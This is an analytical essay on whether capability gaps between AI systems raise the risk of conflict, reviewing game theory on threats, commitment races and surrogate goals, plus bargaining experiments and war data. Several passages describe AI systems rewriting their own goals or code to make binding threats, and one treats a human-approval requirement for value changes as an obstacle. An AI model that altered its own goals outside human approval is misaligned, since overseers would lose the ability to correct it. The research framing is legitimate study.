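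A skilled reasoner might also find settlements that make threats unnecessary. In Clifton's example, one side can prove its military strength only by revealing a secret technology. It could offer to reveal its strength and the technology if the other side commits to not exploiting the secret and to settling the dispute by a lottery that reflects their true odds of winning. He cites a 2022 proof, by himself and Anthony DiGiovanni, that an efficient outcome is always available to agents who can make such conditional disclosures and commitments. But both sides need these abilities, and the less capable one in an unequal pair may lack them.

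### What the weaker reasoner cannot check

Suppose A offers B half of a prize, and B expects to get 30% of it by fighting. B can't tell whether the offer is honest or a trap that would leave it with nothing, so it should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be honest. If A is honest but B trusts it less than that, they end up in a fight that neither wants. A more generous offer lowers the threshold but may also look more suspicious. In some disputes, A could avoid the problem by choosing a settlement simple enough for B to check, such as one where A hands over hardware before B gives up anything.

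Skilled bluffing can also lead to conflict. Suppose A demands something worth 0.3 to B and threatens B with a loss of 1. B should yield only if it thinks the threat is more than 30% likely to be real. If A bluffs so well that B can't tell bluffs from real threats, and B believes that only 20% of A's threats are real, B will refuse every demand and A will carry out the real threats. If B could tell the difference, it would yield to the real threats and ignore the bluffs. A would do better to bluff less often, but only if B notices the change.

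Being easy to read can also endanger B. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and raids the surrounding fields if it is unsure. If the defender can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its claims and always raids. If everyone knows that the defender can't lie, a defender with a strong castle says so, and the attacker infers from silence that the castle is weak. The attacker therefore destroys the castle half the time. If a raid does damage worth 0.2 and destruction does damage worth 1, honesty halves the number of attacks but raises the average damage from 0.2 to 0.5. A system whose opponent reads it perfectly is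 in much the same position as the honest defender.

B may also refuse on principle. Clifton describes an "unforgiving" agent that would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything less than its preferred settlement. He thinks this extreme is unlikely, but training could push systems some way towards it or towards spite. For instance, if developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents, a system can gain by harming an opponent even when it also does itself some harm. If A is a good predictor, it would recognise such a B and not threaten it, unless A would lose little by carrying out the threat.

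### The race to commit first

If a good predictor leaves resolute opponents alone, it pays to be visibly resolute. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can dare (hold course) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with A's first:

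| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If A knows that B will dare, A does best to swerve and get 1 instead of −9. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel therefore wins. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that AI systems could have strong reasons to race for this advantage. He calls agents that care only about the consequences of their choices both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats regardless of how those threats came about. Concern for reputation usually restrains both tendencies, but it may not when the stakes are high enough.

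The race to commit first makes it reasonable for A to accept a higher risk of a crash. Suppose B may already have thrown out its wheel without A noticing. If A expects that both will otherwise swerve, it should throw out its own wheel only if it thinks the chance that B has already done so is below 1 in 6 (17%). If A expects B to commit soon in any case, waiting is worth only 1, and A should throw out its wheel if that chance is below 2 in 7 (29%).

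In Kokotajlo's sense, a side comes second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, even if it does so by predicting a commitment that hasn't been made yet. The more skilled side can therefore end up worse off. Suppose B is a simple program that always dares and can't model its opponent. A predicts this, swerves, and gets 1 while B gets 5. A can't change B's course with threats or arguments, because B doesn't take A into account.

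In the game of Chicken, two systems crash only if both commit to daring before learning about the other. Two simple programs that always dare will always crash. If a good predictor replaces one of them, it swerves and avoids the crash, but gets a lower payoff than the program that dares. Two good predictors can also avoid a crash if each learns about the other before committing. In this game, an unequal pair is therefore safer than two equally simple systems, but not necessarily safer than two equally skilled ones.

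A might instead adopt a policy of never yielding to an opponent built to exploit A's willingness to swerve. Designers who foresaw this would gain nothing by building such an opponent. But if B's designers fixed its behaviour without considering A, or wrongly expected A to give in, both systems dare and each gets −9.

One objection is that any system capable enough to matter would see the danger and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early pushes systems to commit while they still understand little, so they may be much less wise then than they later become. Another objection is that costly fights over threats are rare among people. He answers that an AI can bind itself by changing its own code, may be harder to retaliate against, and may care less about its reputation. He is not certain that the problem is big. A system that is far ahead may be under less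 pressure to commit early, since it can think for longer before any rival can make a binding commitment.

### Commitments that collide

Two systems can try to be fair and still commit to incompatible demands. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into war.

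The two standards can differ only slightly. Suppose A values a share of the prize in proportion to its size, while B has diminishing returns and values a share s at the square root of s. If both get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives A 67% of the prize and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution 62%. If A insists on the first and B on the second, they fight over about 5% of the prize.

Clifton mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness. An agent would accept an unfair demand as often as it can without letting the other agent gain by making it. B could accept A's demand for 67% about 92% of the time, which leaves A with slightly less on average than the 62% B considers fair. Bargaining would then fail about 8% of the time instead of always. But B has to randomize in a way that A can understand and believe.

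An AI could also bind itself by changing what it wants. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI would do this if it expected the change to serve its old goals, cared how others treated it, and could let others at least partly observe the change. They say this challenges the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In one example, two agents get $100 only if they agree how to split it. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 can probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents can't agree and get nothing.

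If many AIs faced this choice and none could see what the others had done, an AI would gain by adopting the new goal until 60% of them had adopted it. According to a new calculation, 36% of negotiations would then fail. If one side could read the other's goals before fixing its own, it would settle for $20 and the negotiation would succeed. As in the game of Chicken, the side that is better at reading its opponent avoids the disaster but gets the worse deal.

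Miller and colleagues think that an AI far more powerful than any other agent would have no need to change its goals in this way. In an unequal pair, the weaker system therefore has more reason to do it. The weaker system may also be able to prove the change more easily, because a more capable opponent can read its code. The stronger system may be unable to prove a change of its own, because the weaker one can't rule out a hidden mechanism that would later restore the old goals. So the weaker system may be better at making credible commitments because it is easier to understand.

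Two AIs can also make incompatible demands because verification takes time. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that can each build a successor locked into demanding 60% of a resource. If each locks in its demand before it can verify what the other has done, their demands add up to 120%. Promising to back down if the demands conflict may not help, because an opponent that sees the promise can exploit it by demanding more.

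The effect of a wider gap on this risk depends on how long each side needs to verify the other's commitment. Suppose each AI would lock in its demand at a random moment in a 100-hour period, unless it had already verified that the other had done so. In a new calculation, the chance of a collision is 19% if both need ten hours to verify a commitment, 2% if both need one hour, and about 10% if one needs ten hours and the other needs one. The same gap therefore reduces the risk if it comes from making one of two slow systems faster, but increases it if it comes from making one of two fast systems slower.

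### Why capability may not be enough

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) considers agents that maximize expected value according to their own beliefs, and divides the causes of costly conflict between them into six kinds. Clifton et al. believe these cover all but a few implausible cases. The last column of the table is an inference about unequal pairs and is not from the paper.

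| Cause of conflict | Example | Possible effect of a wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that a side can't or won't disclose | A country gambles that its rival will soon give up | A learns more about B, but B learns less about A |
| No way to commit to a cooperative deal | Two prisoners inform on each other, though both would gain from silence | A can understand B's promises, but B can't check A's |
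| An indivisible prize and no way to draw lots for it | Two countries claim the same holy site | A can design a lottery, but B may suspect that A has rigged it |
| A bad equilibrium when a better one exists | Two hunters chase hares separately, though a stag hunt would feed both better | A may find the better outcome and propose it |
| Miscoordination | Both drivers dare because each expects the other to swerve | A predicts B better, but B may predict A worse |
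| Fear that the other side punishes cooperation | An agent refuses to cooperate because it expects cooperators to suffer | B may misread A's intentions |

The first four causes can lead to conflict even in equilibrium, where each side correctly anticipates the other's strategy and neither could do better by changing only its own. Miscoordination and fear of punishment require uncertainty or mistakes about what the other side will do. Clifton and colleagues argue that incompatible commitments, a form of miscoordination, could still occur even if agents could disclose information and make commitments perfectly. Agents may have to commit before they know each other's commitments, however capable they are.

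Partial progress could make matters worse. Clifton warns that if systems can make more credible commitments, they might make more threats, and total losses might rise. In a hypothetical case, better commitment technology raises the share of disputes with a threat from 30% to 80%, and the share of refused threats that are carried out from 30% to 90%. The share of threats that are refused falls only from 40% to 25%. Threats are then carried out in 18% of disputes, up from about 4%. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* also notes that when agents can inspect each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments may become more credible and therefore more attractive. This transparency also lets agents verify cooperative commitments, so its net effect is uncertain.

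A capability gap could also prolong the early period that Clifton warns about, when systems can start destructive conflicts but can't yet make credible agreements or foresee how their commitments will turn out. Suppose a system gains one level of ability a month, can launch a destructive attack at level 10, and can make and check binding agreements at level 20. Two equal systems would be in danger for ten months. If B is six months behind A, A can attack from month 10, but B can't check an agreement until month 26, so the danger lasts 16 months. A could build a tool to help B check agreements sooner, but B would have to trust a tool it couldn't fully inspect.

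The lag would matter less if A could protect itself so well during those months that neither side had reason to fight. The example also depends on the assumption that agreements require the same ability from both sides. A more capable system might be able to write a treaty that a less capable one could verify, just as a person who can't solve a Sudoku can still check a completed one. No one knows how much of a treaty between AI systems could be written this way.

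### Making executed threats less harmful

Some researchers try to reduce the damage from failed threats rather than prevent the threats. One proposal is for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that others will threaten instead of something the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first post about it in 2017.

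In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive. She gives herself a strong new desire to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now extort money from her by threatening to make the sphere. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a useless sphere instead of killing her.

After adopting a surrogate goal, Alice should give in to threats as often as she did before. If she gives in less often, threateners have a reason to punish her for adopting the goal, and if she gives in more often, she attracts more threats. An ideal surrogate goal therefore reduces the harm from executed threats without changing their number. Suppose threats are executed in 8% of disputes and each destroys half of what the target values, for an average loss of 4%. If nine tenths of those threats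 target a harmless surrogate goal instead, the average loss falls to 0.4%, but threats are still executed in 8% of disputes.

A safe Pareto improvement generalizes this idea. It is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, however the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they don't have to agree on what is fair or on who would have won. Oesterheld and Conitzer studied the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) for people who let representatives play a game for them and can agree to change the representatives' instructions.

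Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how it could work in Chicken. They give B an extra option, to concede, which is worth 8 to A and nothing to B, so B would never choose it on its own. The players first commit to rules that determine what happens after each writes down "dare" or "swerve". If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A transfers 3 to B. A gets 5, as in the original game, but B gets 3 instead of 1. If both write "dare", a lottery decides between a real crash and mutual swerving. With a 5 in 12 chance of a crash, each player gets −2 on average instead of −9.

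Every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5 in the paper game. This leaves the incentives to dare or swerve unchanged, so the players have no obvious reason to play differently. If they would have crashed in 12% of their games, they now crash in 5%. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that, in randomly generated games, allowing such payments makes safe Pareto improvements substantially more frequent and more valuable than earlier methods did. Both players still have to make joint binding commitments, which an unequal pair may be unable to do.

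### When only one side can use these tools

DiGiovanni describes another safe Pareto improvement, called renegotiation. Suppose A would demand 50% of the say over a future AI's values, while B would demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could instead adopt a program that makes the same demand but, if bargaining fails, proposes that both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. The change takes effect only if both have such programs and their proposals match. If B can't write or verify one, A's program behaves as its original would have, and B sets off the device.

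*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that, under certain assumptions about its beliefs, each agent has reason to renegotiate. Renegotiation limits losses, leaving neither agent worse off than if it had given in completely to the other's demand. But each agent must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different opponents. Otherwise, it may worry that its willingness to renegotiate will encourage the other to demand more. A less capable system could have good reason for this worry and no way to resolve it.

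One player can sometimes bring about a safe Pareto improvement alone by changing how it will act. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) proves exact conditions for this when players make promises whose violation others can detect afterwards. Such promises might suit systems that can't inspect each other's code in advance. Only some games meet the conditions, so one capable system can't always supply the improvement for both.

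A surrogate goal requires only the target to change its goals, but the threatener has to believe the change is real and prefer to threaten the surrogate goal. If the more capable system is the target, the less capable threatener may suspect a trick and threaten the original goal. Baumann points out that the target is then no worse off than before, since it still responds to such threats, but the surrogate goal achieves nothing. If the less capable system is the target, its opponent can probably verify the change, but the target may not know how to make it safely. Baumann suggests that threateners might explain the method to their targets, perhaps in return for slightly better terms.

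A threatener needs to be more confident that a surrogate goal is genuine if its target usually gives in. Suppose A demands 0.3, and would lose 0.1 by carrying out a real threat but nothing by making a harmless object instead. If B refuses 40% of real threats, A prefers the surrogate threat once it is 78% sure that B's new goal is genuine. If B refuses only 10%, A has to be 96% sure, because it rarely has to carry out a real threat and so gains little by switching. A capability gap that makes B more compliant would therefore make surrogate goals harder to use, unless it also made A much better at telling whether B's new goal is genuine.

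The threatener and the target may also disagree about which threat is more attractive. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists imperfect knowledge of this comparison as one of two main obstacles. The target could compensate by making the surrogate threat especially easy to carry out. DiGiovanni's definition of a surrogate goal allows for this by letting the target offer the threatener a small advantage for taking the risk.

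An AI that is protected against the worst outcome may also demand more, because it no longer fears a real war, and its opponent may therefore refuse to join the arrangement. DiGiovanni proposes that an agent should make the same demands whether or not its opponent joins. The existing proofs assume that the two sides commit independently. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that this assumption may not be essential, but the case in which one side announces its commitment first still needs checking. That case is likely when one system is much faster than the other.

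DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default, but worries that early systems or their developers could rule them out through hasty commitments. For example, a rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if it could no longer reach anyone for permission. In his informal experience, current models reason poorly about these ideas even after a good deal of explanation. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test models for commitments and reasoning errors that could make SPIs impossible later.

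## Laboratory experiments with people of unequal strength

In a laboratory, researchers can change two people's relative strength and keep the rest of the dispute the same. The two most relevant experiments use a contest like the one in the earlier bargaining models, where both sides choose how much to spend on fighting. Most participants are students playing for a few dollars.

### A coin flip or a fight

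Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, gave pairs of American students a prize worth $4 that they could not divide. Of the 180 participants, 88 could agree with their partner to flip a fair coin for it, and fought if either refused. The rest had to fight. In a fight, players bought lottery tickets, the owner of the winning ticket took the prize, and nobody got back what they had spent. The stronger player received either 1.5 times or 4 times as many tickets as the weaker player for the same money. Everyone played 30 rounds, switching partners and roles halfway through.

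The stronger player should accept the coin flip if fighting is worth less than half the prize, which is true in this contest up to an advantage of about 2.4 to 1. After paying for tickets, a fight is worth 36% of the prize to the stronger player at 1.5 to 1 and 64% at 4 to 1, so in theory the players should never fight at 1.5 to 1 and always fight at 4 to 1. The students fought in 40% of rounds at 1.5 to 1 and in 63% at 4 to 1.

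The stronger player usually started the fight, refusing the coin 33% of the time with the small advantage and 60% with the large one. The weaker player refused 13% and 6% of the time. Kimbrough and colleagues doubt that feelings about the other player explain the gap between prediction and behaviour. A dislike of inequality would produce fewer fights than predicted in both conditions, and spite would produce more, but they saw more in one condition and fewer in the other. They suggest that players made mistakes. When theory predicts 0% or 100%, any error moves the result towards the middle, and the stronger player had little to gain by choosing correctly. At 4 to 1, refusing the coin was worth an extra 56 cents, and the experimenters paid out only 4 of the 30 rounds.

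Fights were more frequent when one player was four times as strong, but each one used up less of the prize. The two players together spent 38% of its value per fight, compared with about 60% near parity. Averaged over all rounds, including the peaceful ones, they wasted 24% of the prize in both conditions. The contest model correctly predicted that players would spend less in lopsided fights, but they spent more than it predicted in both conditions.

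The coin gave each player half the prize on average, regardless of strength. Increasing the stronger player's advantage therefore also made the only available settlement less proportionate to the players' strengths. Kimbrough and colleagues point out that a coin weighted towards the stronger player could make both prefer peace again. Their experiment supports the claim that parity promotes peace when the settlement is equal, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

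### When the settlement reflects strength

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, removed this problem in half of their experiment. In the main part, 288 students in Munich competed for a prize worth about €11, with a new opponent in each of 30 rounds. In a fight, each unit of effort cost the stronger player 4 points and the weaker player 5, or, in the more unequal version, 2 points and 7. In theory, the stronger player would win 56% of fights in the first version and 78% in the second.

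For some pairs, the laboratory proposed dividing the prize in proportion to these chances. If either player refused, they normally fought. In the other pairs, each player named the share they wanted, and the two fought if their demands added up to more than the prize.

| How the players bargained | Fights with the small gap | Fights with the large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse a proposal that matches their strength | 33.6% | 35.9% |
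| Choose their own demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |

When the proposal came from outside, the gap made no significant difference to how often players fought, which is consistent with Fearon's neutrality result. But his model can't explain why they fought, because the players knew each other's strength and costs, and standard theory predicts no fights in that case. The weaker player caused most of the fights. When the gap was large, weaker players refused 33% of proposals and stronger players refused 9%. Herbst and colleagues suggest that many people care about how they do relative to the other player. Accepting the proposal guaranteed the weaker player the smaller share, so fighting was the only way to have a chance of coming out ahead. Biologists call a similar pattern in animals the desperado effect.

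When the players chose their own demands, the larger gap in strength doubled the rate of fighting. When the players were nearly equal in strength, an even split was an obvious compromise. They asked for half the prize 67% of the time, and 46% of pairs agreed on an even split. With the large gap, only 13% of demands were for half, and fewer than 1% of pairs agreed on an even split.

Herbst and colleagues tested whether players fought only because they didn't know which division to aim for. They showed new participants the proportional split as a suggestion and let them demand whatever they liked. Fights still occurred in 32% of rounds with the small gap and 51% with the large one, so a shared reference point was not enough to prevent them. Their preferred explanation is that people disagree more about the right split, or about their chances in a fight, when the gap is wide. Two AI systems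 with different standards of fairness could have the same difficulty.

The weaker players also bargained hard. Unlike the weaker side in Kubo and Tsuda's simulation, they kept making claims when the gap was large, and 89% of their demands exceeded the 22% share that matched their strength. When pairs agreed, the stronger player got 312 points on average, slightly less than the 319 it averaged in a fight. The weaker player got 178 points by agreeing and only 3 by fighting.

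Here the extra fights raised the total loss. By a new calculation from the averages, players who chose their own demands spent about 15% of the prize per round on fighting when the gap was small and 22% when it was large. Including the part of the prize that peaceful pairs left unclaimed, the losses were about 16% and 27%. When proposals came from outside, players spent close to 19% on fighting at both gaps.

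### Offers and counteroffers

Herbst and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Sieberg and colleagues (2013), in which 144 students at the University of Virginia bargained over $10. If the second player rejected the first player's offer, the sum shrank to $9 and the second player could make a counteroffer. If the first player rejected that, a die decided who won the $9, and each side paid $2 for the fight. The first player's chance of winning the fight was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%.

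About a quarter of the disputes ended in a fight, with no clear difference between 60–40 and 80–20 odds. Players with better odds demanded more, but their opponents were more cautious, and the two changes roughly offset each other. However, demands rose less with strength than theory predicts, and in later rounds fights were more common when the first player had an 80% chance of winning.

Sieberg and colleagues explain most of the pattern with a model in which people make random mistakes, more often when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. The rate of fights fell from about 30% in the first five rounds to 22% in the last five, which is consistent with players making fewer mistakes as they learned. The model predicted somewhat fewer fights than occurred, perhaps because some players enjoyed the gamble or wanted to punish an opponent for rejecting their offer.

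*Power Asymmetry and Escalation in Bargaining* (Vollstädt, 2011) found a clearer effect, but in a game without fighting. Pairs drawn from 244 men in Jena took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank with every rejection. It shrank at a different rate for each player, and the one who lost less by waiting was in the stronger position. About 85% of pairs agreed on the first offer when theory predicted a nearly equal split, and 73% did when it predicted that the player who moved first would get 90%. The average number of rounds rose from 1.4 to 2.4 between the two cases.

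On average, the stronger players opened by asking for 58%, only slightly more than the 53% that first movers asked for near parity, so they didn't cause the delay by demanding everything that theory allowed them. A rejection reduced the sum by 5% for the stronger player in the unequal condition and by 40% for the player in the same role near parity. Some of the extra haggling may therefore have occurred because the stronger players lost less by waiting, rather than because of inequality itself.

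Vollstädt also asked some players to imagine the other's response before confirming each decision, but this did not speed up agreement. Being told to imagine an opponent's response helps much less than being able to predict it accurately, so the result is weak evidence about an AI system that could model its rival in detail.

### How well the settlement fits the balance of power

In Powell's model, the danger comes from a mismatch between a side's share and its chance of winning. This model explains much of the disagreement between these experiments. Herbst and colleagues tested such mismatches by giving nearly equal players the very unequal proposal, and very unequal players the nearly equal one. Another group of nearly equal players could accept or refuse an even split.

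The table orders the conditions with a fixed settlement by the size of the mismatch. The figures marked "about" are new calculations based on players' refusal rates. They account for a rule that imposed the proposal one time in ten when only one player refused.

| Experiment | Stronger player's chance of winning | Share the settlement gave it | Mismatch, in points | Rounds with a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
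| Herbst and colleagues | 56% | 56% | 0 | 34% |
| Herbst and colleagues | 78% | 78% | 0 | 36% |
| Herbst and colleagues | 56% | 50% | 6 | 37% |
| Kimbrough and colleagues | 60% | 50% | 10 | 40% |
| Herbst and colleagues | 78% | 56% | 22 | about 45% |
| Herbst and colleagues | 56% | 78% | 22 | about 57% |
| Kimbrough and colleagues | 80% | 50% | 30 | 63% |

Fighting rises with the mismatch across both experiments. Players have the same relative strength in the third and sixth rows, but the change in the proposal raises the rate of fighting from 37% to about 57%. In an earlier experiment that Herbst and colleagues cite, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) found a similar increase, from 24% to 55%, when they offered equally strong players a 70–30 split instead of an even one. Those players had first won a contest together as allies, which may have strengthened their sense that an even split was right.

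The comparison is rough because the experiments used different prizes and ways of matching players, and several of the differences are small. With the large gap, the increase from 36% to about 45% was statistically significant in the later rounds but not over all 30. The players also had to choose between the settlement and a fight, whereas in Powell's model a satisfied side can simply keep what it has.

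When an outsider adjusted the settlement to the gap in strength, a wide gap led to no more fights than a narrow one. But about a third of disputes ended in a fight even when the settlement matched the gap perfectly, whereas Powell's model predicts none. Who refused also depended on the mismatch between the settlement and the players' strengths. Slightly stronger players refused an even split 35% of the time, although in theory fighting was worth far less to them than the split, while their weaker opponents refused it only 8% of the time. When the proposal gave nearly equal players 78% and 22%, the weaker one refused it 62% of the time.

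These results suggest that a mediator might help prevent fights between unequal AI systems. With the large gap in strength, players fought in 36% of rounds when they could only accept or refuse a proportional proposal, and in 51% when they saw the same proposal but chose their own demands. The benefit came from limiting what players could demand, so a mediator without that authority might help very little. Players of nearly equal strength fought slightly less when left to themselves.

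### Threats and weapons

Fighting was always possible in the experiments described so far, but Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss (1960) varied whether the players could threaten each other at all. PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) describes their game. Two players run trucking companies, Acme and Bolt, and earn more the sooner their goods arrive. Their quickest routes share a single-lane stretch of road, so one truck has to let the other pass. In some versions, one or both players have a gate that can block the other's way.

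According to *The Face of Bargaining*, players found agreement hardest when both had a gate, which let them make threats, and somewhat easier when only one did. They earned the maximum possible only when neither had a gate. Unequal players therefore had less trouble than two players with gates but more than two players without them, so the number of gates predicts the outcome better than the difference between the players does.

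An arms-race experiment by Abbink and co-authors (2019) seems to support the opposite conclusion, because a balance of power helped to keep the peace. Both players can buy weapons in each round, and the one with more can pay to strike. A strike destroys almost all of the victim's ability to earn and leaves it unable to strike back. Part of the benefit of balance may come from the rule that only the player with more weapons can attack. The trucking game has no such rule, and a closed gate delays the opponent without disarming it.

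Deterrence in the arms race was stronger when players could not see each other's stockpiles. This fits the earlier argument that an attacker may hold back because it doubts its first strike will succeed. Trade that benefited both players also made confrontation less likely, but it didn't necessarily stop them from spending heavily on weapons.

Another recent experiment varied the number of people on each side, which is close to varying relative strength. In *Do groups fight more?*, Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023) compared fights between two individuals, two pairs, and a pair and an individual, keeping the expected monetary gain the same. People were more willing to choose conflict when they would fight as part of a group. Greater numbers may therefore encourage aggression for reasons other than a better chance of profit, although copies of one AI system need not behave like human teammates.

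Villeval and co-authors studied a rivalry in which players could keep the status quo or challenge their opponent. Players issued challenges most often when economic prospects were getting worse and least often when prospects were improving. The researchers attribute this to the psychological burden of conflict and to reciprocity, the tendency to answer hostile or friendly acts in kind. Because the experiment changed the players' economic prospects as well as their relative power, it gives only indirect evidence about a rival that attacks because it is falling behind.

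### From students to AI systems

The experimenters made some players stronger but not more intelligent, which is the biggest difference from the original question. A player with cheaper lottery tickets is no better at predicting an opponent, detecting a bluff or designing a treaty. The experiments therefore test a power gap between people of broadly similar ability, and they leave out the ways a better reasoner might avoid or provoke a fight.

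Greater ability would probably mean fewer mistakes, but this could make fights either more or less common. If the students with the coin had followed the theory perfectly, fights would have dropped from 40% to zero when the players were nearly equal and risen from 63% to 100% at 4 to 1. Over the 30 rounds, stronger players with the large advantage did become more likely to refuse the coin. In the Munich experiment, fights became slightly rarer with experience in every main condition except the one where very unequal players chose their own demands.

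Another limit is that the stronger side's expected chance of winning never exceeded about 80% in the bargaining experiments that ended in a fight. In several of the formal models, the risk falls sharply only when the advantage is greater than that. The experiments don't test whether an overwhelming advantage keeps the peace, so an increase in fighting between a 56% and a 78% chance of winning is compatible with a steep decline at higher chances of winning.

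The stakes in these experiments are small. A student who makes a mistake or refuses an insulting offer may lose a few euros, and both players start the next round undamaged. An AI system that loses a fight might lose its hardware permanently or cease to exist. Higher stakes could make both sides more careful. But the laboratory contests typically used up between a third and two thirds of the prize, which made peace unusually valuable. Two AIs disputing control of a large economy might save a much smaller share of it by settling.

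The Munich players knew each other's costs, but some seem to have misjudged how those costs affected their chances. Players could enter possible effort levels for both sides in an on-screen calculator, and Herbst and colleagues used these entries as a rough guide to what the players expected. With the large gap, stronger players put their chance of winning at about 60% and weaker players at about 42%, whereas theory gives 78% and 22%. Not everyone used the calculator, and the errors were too small to rule out a settlement by themselves. But they suggest that a weaker side may fail to recognise its disadvantage even when it has all the relevant numbers. Two AI systems that also had to guess each other's strength could disagree much more about their chances of winning.

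Human feelings about fairness and status may not carry over to AI. In these experiments, the wish for an even split helped nearly equal players agree but made weaker players refuse unequal deals. An AI that cared only about its own resources would accept the 22% that a third of the weaker students turned down. But training could also give an AI a concern for relative standing, and a weak system with that concern might prefer a destructive fight to a peaceful second place, as many of the students did.

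## The record of wars, coercive demands and animal fights

Wars and animal fights involve higher stakes and much wider gaps in strength than the laboratory experiments did. But nobody assigns strength to states or wild animals at random, so if evenly matched opponents fight more often, the reason may be something else they have in common.

### How the studies of war work

Most statistical studies treat each pair of states in each year as one observation. A world of 190 states has 17,955 pairs, and nearly all of them are at peace in any given year. For each pair, researchers record whether a war or a smaller military dispute began, how unequal the two states were, and other facts, such as whether they were neighbours. They estimate how the chance of conflict changes with inequality when the other recorded facts stay the same.

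The usual measure of a state's strength is the Composite Indicator of National Capability. According to the online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War*, it combines the state's shares of six world totals: military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. Despite its name, the index measures power rather than problem-solving ability, so a government that used its soldiers and steel much more cleverly than its neighbour would not score higher for doing so. These studies therefore bear on the question about AI only to the extent that a capability gap produces a gap in power.

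By 1996 the method had produced contradictory results, which Powell listed at the start of his article on stability. Siverson and Tennefoss found that equal power was safer, while Kim and Moul found that a preponderance of power was safer. Maoz found no significant relation, and neither did Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman in their historical data. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that equality was associated with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth. Mansfield found that war was least likely when power was either evenly spread or very unequal, which resembles the pattern in Fearon's model of territory.

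Mansfield, and Singer and his co-authors, measured how concentrated power was among the great powers as a group, while other studies compared the two sides of a particular dispute. A world with one dominant state can still contain many pairs of equally powerful states, so the two kinds of study can have different results without either being wrong.

### Whether equals fight more often

Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. Equal power, an alliance and an advanced economy were each generally associated with war when considered separately. When he considered the conditions together, alliances and advanced economies were associated with peace instead. Pairs in which neither state was overwhelmingly more powerful were still more prone to war, but Bremer ranked this only fifth of six conditions, behind a shared border and the absence of an alliance,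 of an advanced economy and of a democratic government.

A power advantage may have only a small effect on whether a state starts a military confrontation. *The Balance of Power and War* examines which state in a pair starts one, using data from 1816 to 2014. A tenfold advantage in power raises a state's odds of starting a confrontation by about 21%, according to a new calculation from the paper's estimates. Being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23.

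The chapter then counts each pair once and records only whether any confrontation began. By this measure, unequal pairs are less likely to fight. The two results may be compatible, although the chapter presents them as contradictory and does not resolve the contradiction. Suppose that in an equal pair each state starts a confrontation in 1% of years, for a total of 2%. In an unequal pair, the stronger state might start one in 1.3% of years and the weaker in 0.3%, for a total of 1.6%. The stronger state would then be the more frequent aggressor, although the unequal pair would fight less often than the equal one. In both analyses, the predicted change in the chance of conflict was negligible.

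If equals do fight more, uncertainty could be the reason. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, argues from an ultimatum game and from historical data that states know least about each other's position when their power is nearly equal, which makes conflict more likely. The contest formula shows one way this could happen. Suppose each side may misjudge the ratio of their strengths by a factor of 1.5 in its own favour. With m = 1, new calculations give these estimates of the stronger side's chance of winning:

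| True advantage | Weaker side's estimate | Stronger side's estimate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 3 to 1 | 67% | 82% | 15 points |
| 10 to 1 | 87% | 94% | 7 points |
| 100 to 1 | 98.5% | 99.3% | under 1 point |

If the two sides' combined losses from a fight would equal 0.1 of the prize, the disagreement rules out a settlement in the first two rows but not in the last two, so the same error matters less when the gap is wide.

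This reasoning assumes that errors in estimating strength are proportionally the same size whether the gap is small or large. That may be roughly true of governments, which have similar intelligence services and can count each other's tanks, but it may be false of two AI systems that differ greatly in ability. If the weaker system overestimates its own strength tenfold, it will see a true disadvantage of 10 to 1 as an even contest.

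### How a gap arises

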